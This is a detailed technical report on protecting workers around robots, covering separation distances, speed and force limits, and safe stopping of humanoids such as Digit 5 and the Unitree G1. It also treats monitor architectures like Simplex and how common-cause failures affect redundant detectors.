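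The packing cell's 0.20 m is therefore realistic only if the sensor detects a hand or forearm early, or if a barrier stops people from leaning in. For a horizontal field like the scanner's, DGUV gives a reaching distance of 1.20 m, because a person can lean over it with an outstretched arm. With the scanner alone and no barrier, the packing cell would need at least 2.22 m instead of 1.22 m, before adding measurement errors.

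People can also crawl under the field. DGUV reports a test in which 41 of 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over crawled under a field 300 mm above the floor, but only one managed it when the field was at 200 mm. The new edition of ISO 13855 sets 200 mm as the normal maximum height for detecting people who walk in, and permits 300 mm only if the risk assessment supports it.

### People who do not walk at 1.6 m/s

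The fixed approach speed determines the largest term in the packing cell's calculation, but people can move faster. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 excludes running, jumping and falling, as does the previous edition, according to CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*.

Some evidence supports using the standard speeds for ordinary work. In tests that DGUV describes, 20 people each completed 40 cycles of an assembly task beside a robot in virtual reality. Their movements supported both 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for reaching. But the task was routine, so the tests provide little evidence about how fast someone moves when they are late for a break or have just tripped.

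If a worker ran into the packing cell at 4 m/s, the required distance would be 2.30 m. With a field of 1.22 m, the worker could reach the arm after about 0.2 s, when the arm has barely begun to brake and is still moving at about 0.8 m/s.

Enlarging the field to account for people who run would make the robot stop much more often. A fence with an entrance that forces people to turn would probably work better, as would moving the cell away from a corridor or an emergency exit.

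Some research assumes that people move slower than the standard speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small, and describes the resulting distance as conservative. With the study's reaction and stopping times, using 1.6 m/s would add 18 cm to that distance. A hand can still move at 2 m/s in a small workspace, though walking might be limited.

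### Experiments on safety and productivity

A larger distance is safer but leaves the arm less time to work. In 2013 Jeremy Marvel, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed ways to measure both effects. Kumar, Arora and Sahin (2019), in *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays*, give the definitions:

productivity = task time without people / task time with people

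safety score = (distance between person and robot)² / speed of the robot's tool

The packing arm scores about 1.5 when it moves at 1.0 m/s with a person 1.22 m away, and the same when it moves at 0.25 m/s with a person 0.61 m away. A robot that never moves is perfectly safe by this measure but does no work. The score is useful for comparing settings, but an average over many runs can hide one dangerous approach.

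In later NIST work, Marvel and Norcross used two laser scanners to track people near a suspended arm. According to Kumar and colleagues, the two researchers saw a need for more precise tracking. Kumar's team instead mounted three rings of eight distance sensors on a UR10 arm that packed ten products into a box. A person walked a fixed path through the workspace, and the team replayed the recorded movements to compare the rings with a simulated scanner and with motion capture.

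The typical (root-mean-square) distance error was 63 mm for the rings and 128 mm for the scanner, and the arm got more done with the rings. Much of this advantage probably came from measuring at the arm itself, since the scanner measured from the robot's base and the researchers had to add 0.82 m for the arm's reach. Settings that used the relative speed of person and arm scored better on safety than those that used only the arm's speed. However, the gaps between the eight sensors left blind spots, and the formula requires the worst-case error, which can't be determined from a typical error of 63 mm.

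In 2019, Byner, Matthias and Ding published a study of dynamic monitoring, which adjusts the arm's speed as the distance changes. More recent work shows how much productivity may depend on the assumptions about people. Parma and colleagues compared the standard speed limit, which assumes the person moves at a fixed 1.6 m/s, with a controller that predicts the person's movement from measured speed and acceleration. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, a UR10e arm completed 41 laps of its task under the standard limit and 994 with the predictive controller.

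The faster controller also strayed far from its planned path. A second version that limits this deviation cut the average path error by 63%. The extra laps come with less protection against sudden movements, because both versions give up part of the usual worst-case assumption. They treat the person's acceleration as constant while the arm stops and rely on a 25 cm margin to absorb errors. With their settings, an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 0.55 s to react and stop, and a hand that suddenly reaches out at 2 m/s could travel up to 1.1 m in that time.

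Results from working factories are more modest. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, recorded where people walked in two production cells over several shifts. They replayed the recorded paths against different field sizes and counted the stops each would have caused. A large field allows a fast arm, but people passing by keep stopping it. A small field causes fewer stops but requires a slower arm or harder braking. The software picks the field that minimises

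*c*ₛ × (stop rate) + *c*ₚ × (1 − *v*/*v*ₙ)

Here *c*ₛ is the time lost per stop, *c*ₚ is the penalty for running slowly, *v* is the speed the field allows, and *v*ₙ is the arm's normal speed.

For one cell, the researchers proposed reducing the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. If the packing cell used image confirmation and made the same reduction, its arm could move at only 0.72 m/s, so the change would be worthwhile only if it prevented enough stops. The camera in the study had no control over the robot, and a safety engineer had to approve each new field. A perception error could therefore lead to a poor recommendation but could not disable the protection.

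Bajrami and colleagues contrast their 9% with the results of an earlier method by Scalera and colleagues, which recalculates the safety zones while the robot runs. Under idealised perception, that method cut task time by up to 26.5% compared with a similar dynamic method, and by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones. Two factory cells are too few to establish a typical gain, but they are better evidence of what a factory can expect today.

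### Combining distance with force limits

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) expresses the distance rule as a limit on the arm's speed, and does the same for power and force limiting, which permits gentle contact. This makes the two easy to combine, so the arm can run fast while people are far away and slow to a safe contact speed when they come near.

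Svarny and colleagues calculated that contact speed for a KUKA arm hitting a person's chest:

*v* = *pA* / √(*μk*)

The permitted pressure *p* is 2.4 million pascals, the contact area *A* is 1 cm², and the chest's stiffness *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre. The combined effective mass *μ* is 9.2 kg, based on 40 kg for the person and about 12 kg for the moving part of the arm. These values give a speed of 0.50 m/s, but the researchers used 0.42 m/s to be cautious.

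That speed might not suit the packing cell. With a 5 kg box, the same arm's limit would fall to 0.44 m/s. If a corner of the box touched the person over only half a square centimetre, the original limit would halve to 0.25 m/s, before accounting for the box's mass. The limit would have to be even lower if the person's hand could be trapped.

Svarny and colleagues' experiment used a depth camera and software that locates body keypoints such as the nose and wrists. In an earlier demonstration on a small Nao humanoid, Švarný, Straka and Hoffmann added 15 cm of clearance around the head and 10 cm around a simulated sharp tool (*Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction*, 2018). Because a keypoint is a single point, both systems also add a margin for the surrounding body. For the KUKA arm, the margin raised the basic stopping distance from 1.17 m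 to 1.28 m between the gripper and the nose, and to 1.33 m between the gripper and the wrist.

The KUKA arm repeated its task 20 times under each of several rules while a person repeatedly replaced an object. One rule stopped the arm whenever anyone came within a fixed distance of its base. The arm finished faster when the system instead measured the distances between the arm and the person's body parts, and slowed the arm before stopping it. The fastest of the protective rules slowed the arm when any tracked body part came near and stopped it only for the head, which the arm must not hit even gently. None of the equipment was safety-rated, and the researchers note that something blocking the camera's view could distort the measured distance.

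If 0.25 m/s proved to be a safe contact speed in the packing cell, the arm would have to start slowing when a person is 1.09 m away and could keep packing slowly beside them. This distance is only 13 cm shorter than for a full stop, so the main gain is that the arm can continue working.

If the camera misses someone, the arm may hit them at 1 m/s. To protect a person whom every sensor has missed, a force limit must apply all the time, and this arm would then have to pack at a quarter of its normal speed.

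## Stopping robots that fall when power is cut

The stops described so far all cut the power as a last resort. When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes lock the joints and hold it in place for as long as necessary, without electricity or working software. Machinery standards assume that a stopped machine can rest in this state. Ding and colleagues call such machines fail-passive. Many faults, like a broken cable or a dead power supply, cut the power themselves and so stop the arm. For other faults, the designer only has to show that the power goes off when it should.

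Cutting power isn't a safe way to stop a humanoid robot standing on two legs. A controller keeps the robot upright by continually measuring the body's tilt and adjusting the joints. Without power, these corrections end and the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Locking the joints wouldn't help, because a robot frozen in mid-stride also topples.

Such a fall can be serious. Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a humanoid for factories and warehouses, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s and the fall would release more than 1,000 joules. That is roughly 4,000 times the energy the PACS filter allows an arm to have when it touches a hand that is free to move away.

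A humanoid's safe state is therefore a balanced standstill with the power on, which lasts only as long as the sensors, computer, motors and battery keep working. An abrupt halt can throw the robot off balance, so stopping faster is not always safer. The robot can stop quickly when both feet are on the ground, but a stop signal that arrives mid-step takes longer to carry out because the robot first has to put its other foot down in a place that lets it come to rest.

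### The Siemens humanoid cell

The Siemens cell used earlier to illustrate detection, evaluation and reaction comes from an August 2026 study by Ding and colleagues, which examined how much of a humanoid's stop function existing standards can cover. Their robot, a G1 EDU from the Chinese company Unitree, carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor, in a 3 m by 1.5 m area. The conveyor enclosed most of the area, and the light curtain covered the open side.

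The safety controller sends its stop message to the robot by radio using PROFIsafe, a protocol that lets ordinary radio equipment carry safety signals. Each message has a sequence number and a checksum, so the receiver can tell if one is missing or damaged. A watchdog timer also stops the robot if no valid message arrives within 192 ms.

A program on an ordinary Linux computer in the robot receives the message and commands the walking policy to bring the robot to a balanced halt. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this to a category 1 stop, although the motors stay powered, as in a category 2 stop.

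The researchers compared the cell with the Siemens reference design mentioned earlier, an emergency stop for a conventional machine:

| Step | Conventional machine | PFH | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain and button, which engineers can rate in the same way |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller, which engineers can rate in the same way |
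| Reaction | Two contactors that cut the motor power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Radio link, onboard computer and walking policy, with no established PFH |
| **Total** | | **7.35 × 10⁻⁹** | **None** |

The conventional machine has two contactors, which are heavy-duty electrical switches, so one can still cut the power if the other sticks. The controller checks that both work. With them, the complete function fails dangerously about once in 136 million hours, which is better than PL e requires. The humanoid cell has no contactors because opening them would make the robot fall.

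The total for the cell can't be calculated without a figure for the reaction, so the cell has no performance level, however good its light curtain is. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim a performance level for the whole system. They also note that the detection and evaluation figures are for the reference design, so the humanoid cell would need its own calculation.

If its figures were similar, detection and evaluation would account for less than 1% of the failures that PL d allows, leaving nearly all the rest for the robot. At the packing cell's ten entries an hour, the robot could still fail only about one stop in ten million.

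The researchers plan to develop a safety-rated computer for the robot, which would solve part of the problem. The robot's receipt of the stop message could then be certified, but the walking policy would still have to bring the robot to a standstill and keep it upright. A software fault, a lost sensor signal or a motor at its limit could still make the robot fall, even several minutes after the stop, while a worker is standing next to it. Nobody has established how often this happens.

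### How far away people have to be

Ding and colleagues also worked out how long each step of a stop takes:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Setting |
| The safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| The radio link carries the message | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Measurement and watchdog setting |
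| The robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| The robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Video measurement |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 s if the radio takes 39 ms. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in that time. A light curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide adds a reach allowance of 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm, which brings the total distance to 1.89 m.

However, 39 ms is only the upper end of the normal radio delay, and a message can take up to 192 ms before the watchdog intervenes. With a 192 ms delay, the stop takes 1.27 s and the person covers 2.04 m, or 2.17 m with the reach allowance. A designer should use the distance for this longer delay, since the radio link may well be slow when somebody walks in.

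Either distance is longer than the cell's shorter side. The light curtain would have to stand well outside the area where the robot works, and the space between them would have to stay empty. With the packing cell's arm, the person covers only 0.72 m.

The robot may also be walking towards the light curtain. At 0.5 m/s, it could cover up to 0.64 m in 1.27 s. Ding and colleagues limit this by restricting where the robot may walk and how fast. But the one-second standstill time is only the longest they measured, so a stop that begins at a worse moment in the stride, or with a heavy box instead of a small cube, could take longer.

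### When the robot loses contact

When a radio link fails completely, the robot has to stop without receiving a command. The researchers tested this three times in each of four ways: switching off the radio access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the cable leading to it, and stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s and did not fall.

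The slowest of these stops took about as long as the 1.27 s calculated from the watchdog limit, which is another reason to use the larger distance. The trials also show that a humanoid can lose the signal without falling, provided that the robot itself can still balance. But 12 stops without a fall are too few to rule out rare failures. The true rate of falls could still be as high as 22% per stop, at 95% confidence.

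All four faults were outside the robot. A crashed onboard computer or a failed joint motor would be a harder test because the robot would lose part of what it needs to stay upright. Ding and colleagues left the rate of false stops and the effect of walking speed on stopping distance to a follow-up study.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A humanoid may not be able to stop safely from every position. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict which positions it can stop safely from. Three of the researchers also worked on the Siemens cell.

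They start with a fixed stopping policy, which brings the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. For each state *x* of the robot, meaning its posture and movement at one moment, they define

*V*(*x*) = Pr[ the robot reaches the stance in time, with no failure on the way | the stop begins in state *x* ]

A failure is a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint that exceeds its limits. A state counts as stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least some threshold *α*. Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so the researchers estimate it with a method called PRISM:

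1. They record the robot's states while it carries out its task.
2. They place a simulated robot in one of these states, trigger the stop, and note whether it succeeds.
3. They train the network to predict the outcome from the state.
4. They find the parts of the task where its predictions are worst, take more samples there, and train it again.

The simulator prevents a lot of damage, because each label would otherwise require a real robot to attempt a stop that might end in a fall. The last step matters because most moments in a task are easy to classify, so the network learns little from them.

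In the test task, a G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it. The simulated results were:

| Sampling method | Recorded runs | Samples | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |

PRISM needed about 40% less data to come close to the best result. About 28% of the states in the evenly sampled data were unstoppable, which is worrying for safety because a stop triggered at a random moment in this task would have failed more than a quarter of the time.

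Most of these failures were collisions rather than falls. The stopping policy does not account for the surroundings, so the upper body hit something on its way to the set position while the legs stood still. The risk was highest while the robot picked up or put down the object. A stopping policy that held the arms still, or pulled them back the way they had come, might avoid many of these collisions. Sun and colleagues suggest using the failures to improve the stopping policy, which would probably help more than improving the prediction.

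The monitor can also trigger a stop before the robot enters an unstoppable state. This works for a robot that is gradually losing its balance, but not if the task itself takes the robot through unstoppable states, because the robot would then stop every time it reached for the cart.

On recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unstoppable states but also rejected 30% of stoppable ones. With evenly sampled training data, it recognised 93.3% and rejected 23%, so PRISM's small advantage came with more false alarms. The test used five recorded runs, and the correct answers came from simulated stops starting from the recorded states. It therefore measures how well the network predicts the simulator's results, but not how often those results match what the real robot would do.

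The predictions get worse when conditions differ from the training data. When the researchers raised the friction of the simulated floor, recognition of unstoppable states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot's feet slide a little during a hard stop on a slippery floor, but with more friction they hold and the robot tips over their edges. In a real factory, a new rubber mat could have the same effect.

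### Stopping only when two predictions agree

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), published in September, addresses what the robot should do when a safe stop is no longer possible. Its method, Safe-Stop, combines a learned stopping policy with two predictions. One network learns from the actual outcomes of the stopping policy, much as in PRISM. The other learns from a calculation that works backwards from success and failure, known as a Hamilton-Jacobi backup. In its usual form it is

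*V*(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max[ *ℓ*(*x*), *V*(*x*′) ] }

Here *g* is negative if the robot has failed, *ℓ* is positive once it has reached a safe standstill, and *x*′ is the state one step later. *V* is positive only if the robot can reach that standstill without failing first. The second network can therefore learn from how close the robot came to failing, while the first learns only from whether the stop worked.

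The robot attempts the stop only if both networks predict success. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement so that the robot falls more slowly. The stopping policy and the networks don't depend on the policy that was running beforehand, so developers can use them for new tasks without retraining them.

Requiring agreement should reduce the number of stops the robot wrongly attempts. But the fallback is still a fall, and even a damped fall by a 129 kg robot could injure somebody standing beside it. Ding and colleagues observe that researchers studying falling robots have mostly tried to keep the robot upright or limit damage to it. Limiting damage to the robot does not necessarily make the fall safe for people nearby.

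### Why a prediction is not a failure rate

Sun and colleagues raised the share of unstoppable states that their monitor recognised to 99.4% by changing its threshold, but at that setting it also rejected 38% of stoppable states. They conclude that recognition above 99% "fundamentally satisfies" the requirements of SIL 2. The paper defines a higher threshold as more cautious, but in its results lower thresholds are more cautious, so anyone who reuses the threshold should check its direction.

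A 99% success rate does not meet SIL 2, at least for a robot that has to stop often. The figure probably comes from a separate scale in IEC 61508 for safety functions that have to act no more than once a year, where a SIL 2 function may fail in up to one demand in 100. For functions that act more often, the limit is fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the same as for the packing cell.

The monitor's error rate is far too high for SIL 2. Suppose a humanoid does this task while people enter its area at random moments, ten times an hour. The robot is in an unstoppable state 28% of the time, and the monitor fails to recognise 0.6% of these states. About one entry in 570 would then find the robot in a state that the monitor wrongly rates as stoppable, which is one failed stop every 57 hours. The SIL 2 limit is one in a million hours. Some failed stops would hurt nobody, but to meet the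 limit, only about one in 17,000 could cause harm, which is unlikely.

Even a far more accurate monitor would leave more to prove, because the percentage applies to one task, one simulator and one stopping policy, and doesn't include breakdowns of the computer that runs the network. Five months later, Ding and colleagues took the more cautious view that a learned monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate, which seems right. The monitor may still be worth having as an extra layer, for example to slow the robot down in positions from which it stops badly.

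### Digit 5 and the seated robot

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company dealt with these problems in its commercial robot, Digit. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell whenever it lost contact with that controller. Next, they put a separate safety controller on board, which can intervene if the main control system has a fault or makes a bad decision. It also brings the robot to a controlled stop before the power goes off, including when radio contact is lost.

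Agility did not consider this enough to protect people, so every Digit it had deployed by then worked behind barriers. If nobody can enter the area where the robot might fall, cutting its power is safe again. Digit 5 can work at heights of up to 2.2 m, so a fence would have to stand at least that far from anywhere its feet may be, plus some room for a dropped load.

That takes up a lot of floor space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own enclosure (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). The company presented Digit 5 as the solution in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026), dated 15 September. Agility uses "cooperative safety" to mean that the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers.

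Digit 5 detects people using several kinds of sensor and the company's own AI software, with the detection running on an Nvidia computer inside the robot. When it detects someone, it responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the announcement quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move.

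Sitting is the most interesting of the three responses because the robot would depend on its balance controller only while it sits down, instead of for the whole time that a worker is nearby. A seated robot has a low centre of gravity, and if its posture is stable without power, its motors can be switched off like those of a fixed arm. But the designer has to include the time taken to sit down in the separation distance. If detecting a person and sitting down took three seconds together, the person could walk 4.8 m in that time. The robot would have to start sitting before the person came that close, so it could not use this response for somebody who steps out from behind a nearby shelf.

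Agility also points to more than 65,000 hours of operation, but those hours came from earlier models behind barriers, so they are weak evidence about working among people. Even if all those hours had been relevant and free of dangerous failures, they would only show, at 95% confidence, that the dangerous failure rate is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 46 times the highest rate PL d allows. Claims Journal reports that legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots.

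Dangerous failures become more frequent as a fleet grows. If 500 robots each only just met PL d, one of them would fail dangerously every 2,000 hours on average. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics, a maker of safety equipment, on a hand-held stop device and on sensing from outside the robot. Like any emergency stop, the device can only supplement automatic protection. Outside sensors could be more useful because they can detect people hidden from the robot's cameras by a shelf or its own body, but the stop still depends on the robot's balance.

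The planned dates have varied. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* gave early 2027 as the target for full commercial availability. In August 2026, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that the first units would reach customers in December, with wider deployment after Agility had gathered operating and safety data. Koetsier wrote in October that Digit 5 would ship in 2027.

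Certification lags behind the announcements. An earlier Digit apparently passed a safety inspection in November 2025 that Agility described as "OSHA-recognized", after the US workplace safety agency, but Pearl mentions no such result for Digit 5. NVIDIA says the testing company TÜV Rheinland is still inspecting whether the computer is ready for certification. A certificate for the computer would not cover what share of people the software misses or how often the robot falls while stopping. The international standard for balancing robots is also unfinished. A buyer who wants to remove the barriers should therefore ask Agility for a PFH that covers the robot coming to a standstill or sitting down, and for the longest time this can take.

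## Keeping the layers independent and adding up their protection

A fixed arm and a humanoid need different ways of stopping, but both use the same basic safety design, in which a learned policy performs the task and a simpler system takes over when somebody is in danger. This protects people only if whatever disables one layer leaves the other working.

### A simple controller that overrides a capable one

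Control engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, it combines a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update software while those systems were running. In the packing cell, the learned policy is the high-performance controller, the protective stop takes the place of the safe controller, and the scanner and safety-rated computer act as the monitor.

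*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems with learned parts that engineers cannot verify completely. Engineers must then show that the simpler parts are safe, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two ways to do this. The first is to verify the monitor, the switch and the safe controller thoroughly in advance. In an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, for example, the safe controller is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The second is for the computer to keep calculating a safe way out while the machine runs, and fall back on the most recent one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks made while the machine runs can replace advance verification of the safe controller,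 which can then be a neural network. Thumm and Althoff's shield, described earlier, also uses the second method.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) study this limit for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the safe controller can recover, and the untrusted controller may run only in the part that engineers have certified. A cautious estimate of the region therefore leads to more interventions. In the packing cell, the separation distance of 1.22 m sets the boundary.

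In the original design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to hand control back. The packing cell does this through its reset and restart.

Designers of self-driving cars use a similar arrangement called doer and checker. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version in which the doer proposes what the car should do and the checker allows the proposal or intervenes, with a separate fallback. This checker evaluates the doer's outputs, whereas the packing cell's scanner needs no information from the policy, so the policy cannot mislead it.

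Keeping the checker simple is difficult. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a monitor should be verifiable, sensitive to real danger and tolerant of harmless situations, but that a conventional design can achieve only two of the three. The packing cell's scanner is verifiable and sensitive, but it stops the arm even for a harmless pallet truck. The camera network can learn to tolerate pallet trucks, but nobody can verify it to the same standard.

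### What the layers must not share

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, give a good example of physical separation. Their design for driverless freight trains has two detection channels with different cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and no communication between the channels. A robot cell also needs separate training data and a clear rule about which computer controls the motors:

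| Part | What can go wrong if the layers share it | Separation in the packing cell |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Dirt, glare or a shifted mount affects both layers | The scanner and the camera work on different principles and have separate mounts |
| Computer | A crash or an overload stops both programs | The safety controller runs none of the camera software |
| Power | A voltage dip corrupts both layers without switching them off | Each layer has its own monitored supply |
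| Network | Heavy traffic delays both stop signals | The scanner has its own cable to the safety controller |
| Training data | Both networks miss the kinds of people that the data left out | The scanner needs no training data |
| Authority over the motors | The policy's computer cancels a stop or raises the speed limit | Only the safety controller can release the arm |

A complete power cut is harmless for this arm, though not for a humanoid.

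Shared training data can also make the monitor and the policy fail together. If a company builds both from the same vision model, and that model fails to recognise a crouching worker, the policy will not avoid the worker and the monitor will not stop the arm.

Using different types of sensors helps keep the layers independent, but the sensors can still share weaknesses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of radar and laser sensors on cars. The software for both sometimes has trouble telling a stationary object from the background, so both may miss the same object. The paper concludes that designers can reduce such common factors but not eliminate them.

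Some faults arise before the layers' results are combined. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen or delayed images and calibration errors, which shift the measured positions while every sensor still appears healthy. If a pallet truck bumps the packing cell's camera, the camera may still produce sharp images but place people 30 cm from where they are. Fixed markers in the scene would reveal the shift. Deliberate interference can also defeat several layers at once, so designers have to protect the whole safety system against unauthorised access.

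### Adding stops and muting protection

A camera that can only add stops leaves the scanner's protection intact. The situation changes if the camera may mute the scanner, which means switching it off temporarily while the camera system confirms that the area is clear. The same camera fault then has quite different results:

| Camera fault | If the camera can only add stops | If the camera can mute the scanner |
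|---|---|---|
| It misses a worker | The scanner still stops the arm | The arm may keep moving |
| It reports a person who is not there | The arm stops unnecessarily | The scanner stays on and may stop the arm unnecessarily |
| Its computer crashes | The scanner still works | The scanner stays off unless muting ends automatically |
| It freezes on an image of an empty cell | The scanner still works | The scanner stays off unless a separate check detects the old image |

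While the scanner is off, only the camera protects workers. Suppose the packing cell's designer lets the camera mute the scanner for pallet trucks, and one worker an hour walks in beside a truck. If every miss is dangerous, the camera must miss fewer than one in a million of these workers to keep dangerous misses below 10⁻⁶ an hour, however reliable the scanner is.

An aircraft incident shows the risk of making one system's alarm depend on the state of another. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 on which two engines flamed out over Europe in 2005, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used commands from the one rated healthier. That computer gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps.

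A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably to avoid false alarms, the same reason a factory has for muting a scanner. Investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger the warning.

### NVIDIA's camera-based design

In 2026 NVIDIA published a design that uses muting, the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint. It monitors robots with cameras mounted around the building instead of on the robot. The design has four stages:

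1. The perception software detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images. It reports events, such as someone entering a marked area.
2. An input monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections, damaged images and scenes unlike the training data.
3. An event integrator combines reports from several cameras. It passes on only those with high confidence and discards any that arrive too late.
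4. The decision logic commands a stop, changes the robot's speed or mutes the robot's onboard protection.

The decision logic runs on what NVIDIA calls a safety island, a part of the chip with its own power, clock signals and connections. A crash of the main AI software should therefore not crash the decision logic. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3.

NVIDIA's main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift moves very slowly or stops. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the decision logic mutes the onboard protection and the forklift works at full speed. If a worker steps into the loading area or the input monitor finds a problem, the protection comes back on.

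The decision logic depends entirely on the perception software's reports, although NVIDIA says it "always knows whether people are present in the loading area". If that software misses a worker in a clear, familiar image, the input monitor detects no problem and the safety island correctly carries out the wrong decision. The isolated processor protects against crashes and hardware faults, but the cameras' miss rate still determines whether muting is safe.

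Suppose workers step into the loading area twice an hour while the protection is off, and the system must meet PL d. If every miss is dangerous, the cameras can miss at most one entry in two million. If only one miss in 100 leads to danger, because most workers stay out of the trailer, the cameras can miss at most one in 20,000. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer example as a safety concept, but such an inspection does not establish the cameras' miss rate.

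A high confidence threshold in the event integrator prevents false reports, but a report that a worker has entered should restore the protection even when confidence is low. Discarding a late report is also dangerous if it is the only one about a worker. Users can change both rules. A safer rule would mute the protection only while fresh images confirm that the area is clear, and restore it whenever that confirmation stops.

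A designer could also avoid relying on the cameras alone. A safety-rated light curtain at the entrance to the loading area could restore the forklift's protection whenever someone comes through. Alternatively, the entrance could have a gate that must stay locked while the protection is off. With either device, the designer must still make sure that nobody is already inside when muting begins.

### Two detectors that each miss one entry in 1,000

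If two detectors work side by side and either can stop the arm, a person is unprotected only when both miss. If the misses are independent, the probability is

*P*(both miss) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one entry in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as glare or an unusual posture, that defeats both detectors. Those misses alone amount to one entry in 10,000. The remaining 0.0009 can still coincide by chance:

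*P*(both miss) = 0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

The common cause makes joint misses about 100 times as frequent. At ten entries an hour, the packing cell would miss a person once every 1,000 hours instead of once every 100,000. Neither rate meets PL d, which allows one miss per million hours.

The common cause matters even more when the detectors are better. If two detectors each miss one entry in 10,000, independent misses would coincide only once in 100 million entries, well within the limit. But the pair would meet the limit only if fewer than about one miss in 1,100 had a common cause, and improving each detector on easy cases would not achieve that.

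### Voting rules and their confusing names

The result also depends on how many detectors have to report a person before the arm stops. In this table, each detector misses one entry in 1,000 and causes one false stop per shift:

| Rule for stopping the arm | Misses if independent | Misses if a tenth have a cause common to all | False stops per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two detectors reports a person | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
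| Both of two detectors report a person | 1 in 500 | 1 in 530 | Almost none |
| At least two of three report a person | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9,800 | Almost none |
| Any of three reports a person | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |

A third detector adds little protection against anything that makes all the detectors fail together. It does allow a two-of-three rule, under which the robot stops when at least two detectors report a person. This rule protects people almost as well as stopping when either of two detectors reports a person, and it avoids most false stops. However, the figures showing almost no false stops assume that false alarms are independent, and a coat on a hook could fool all the detectors.

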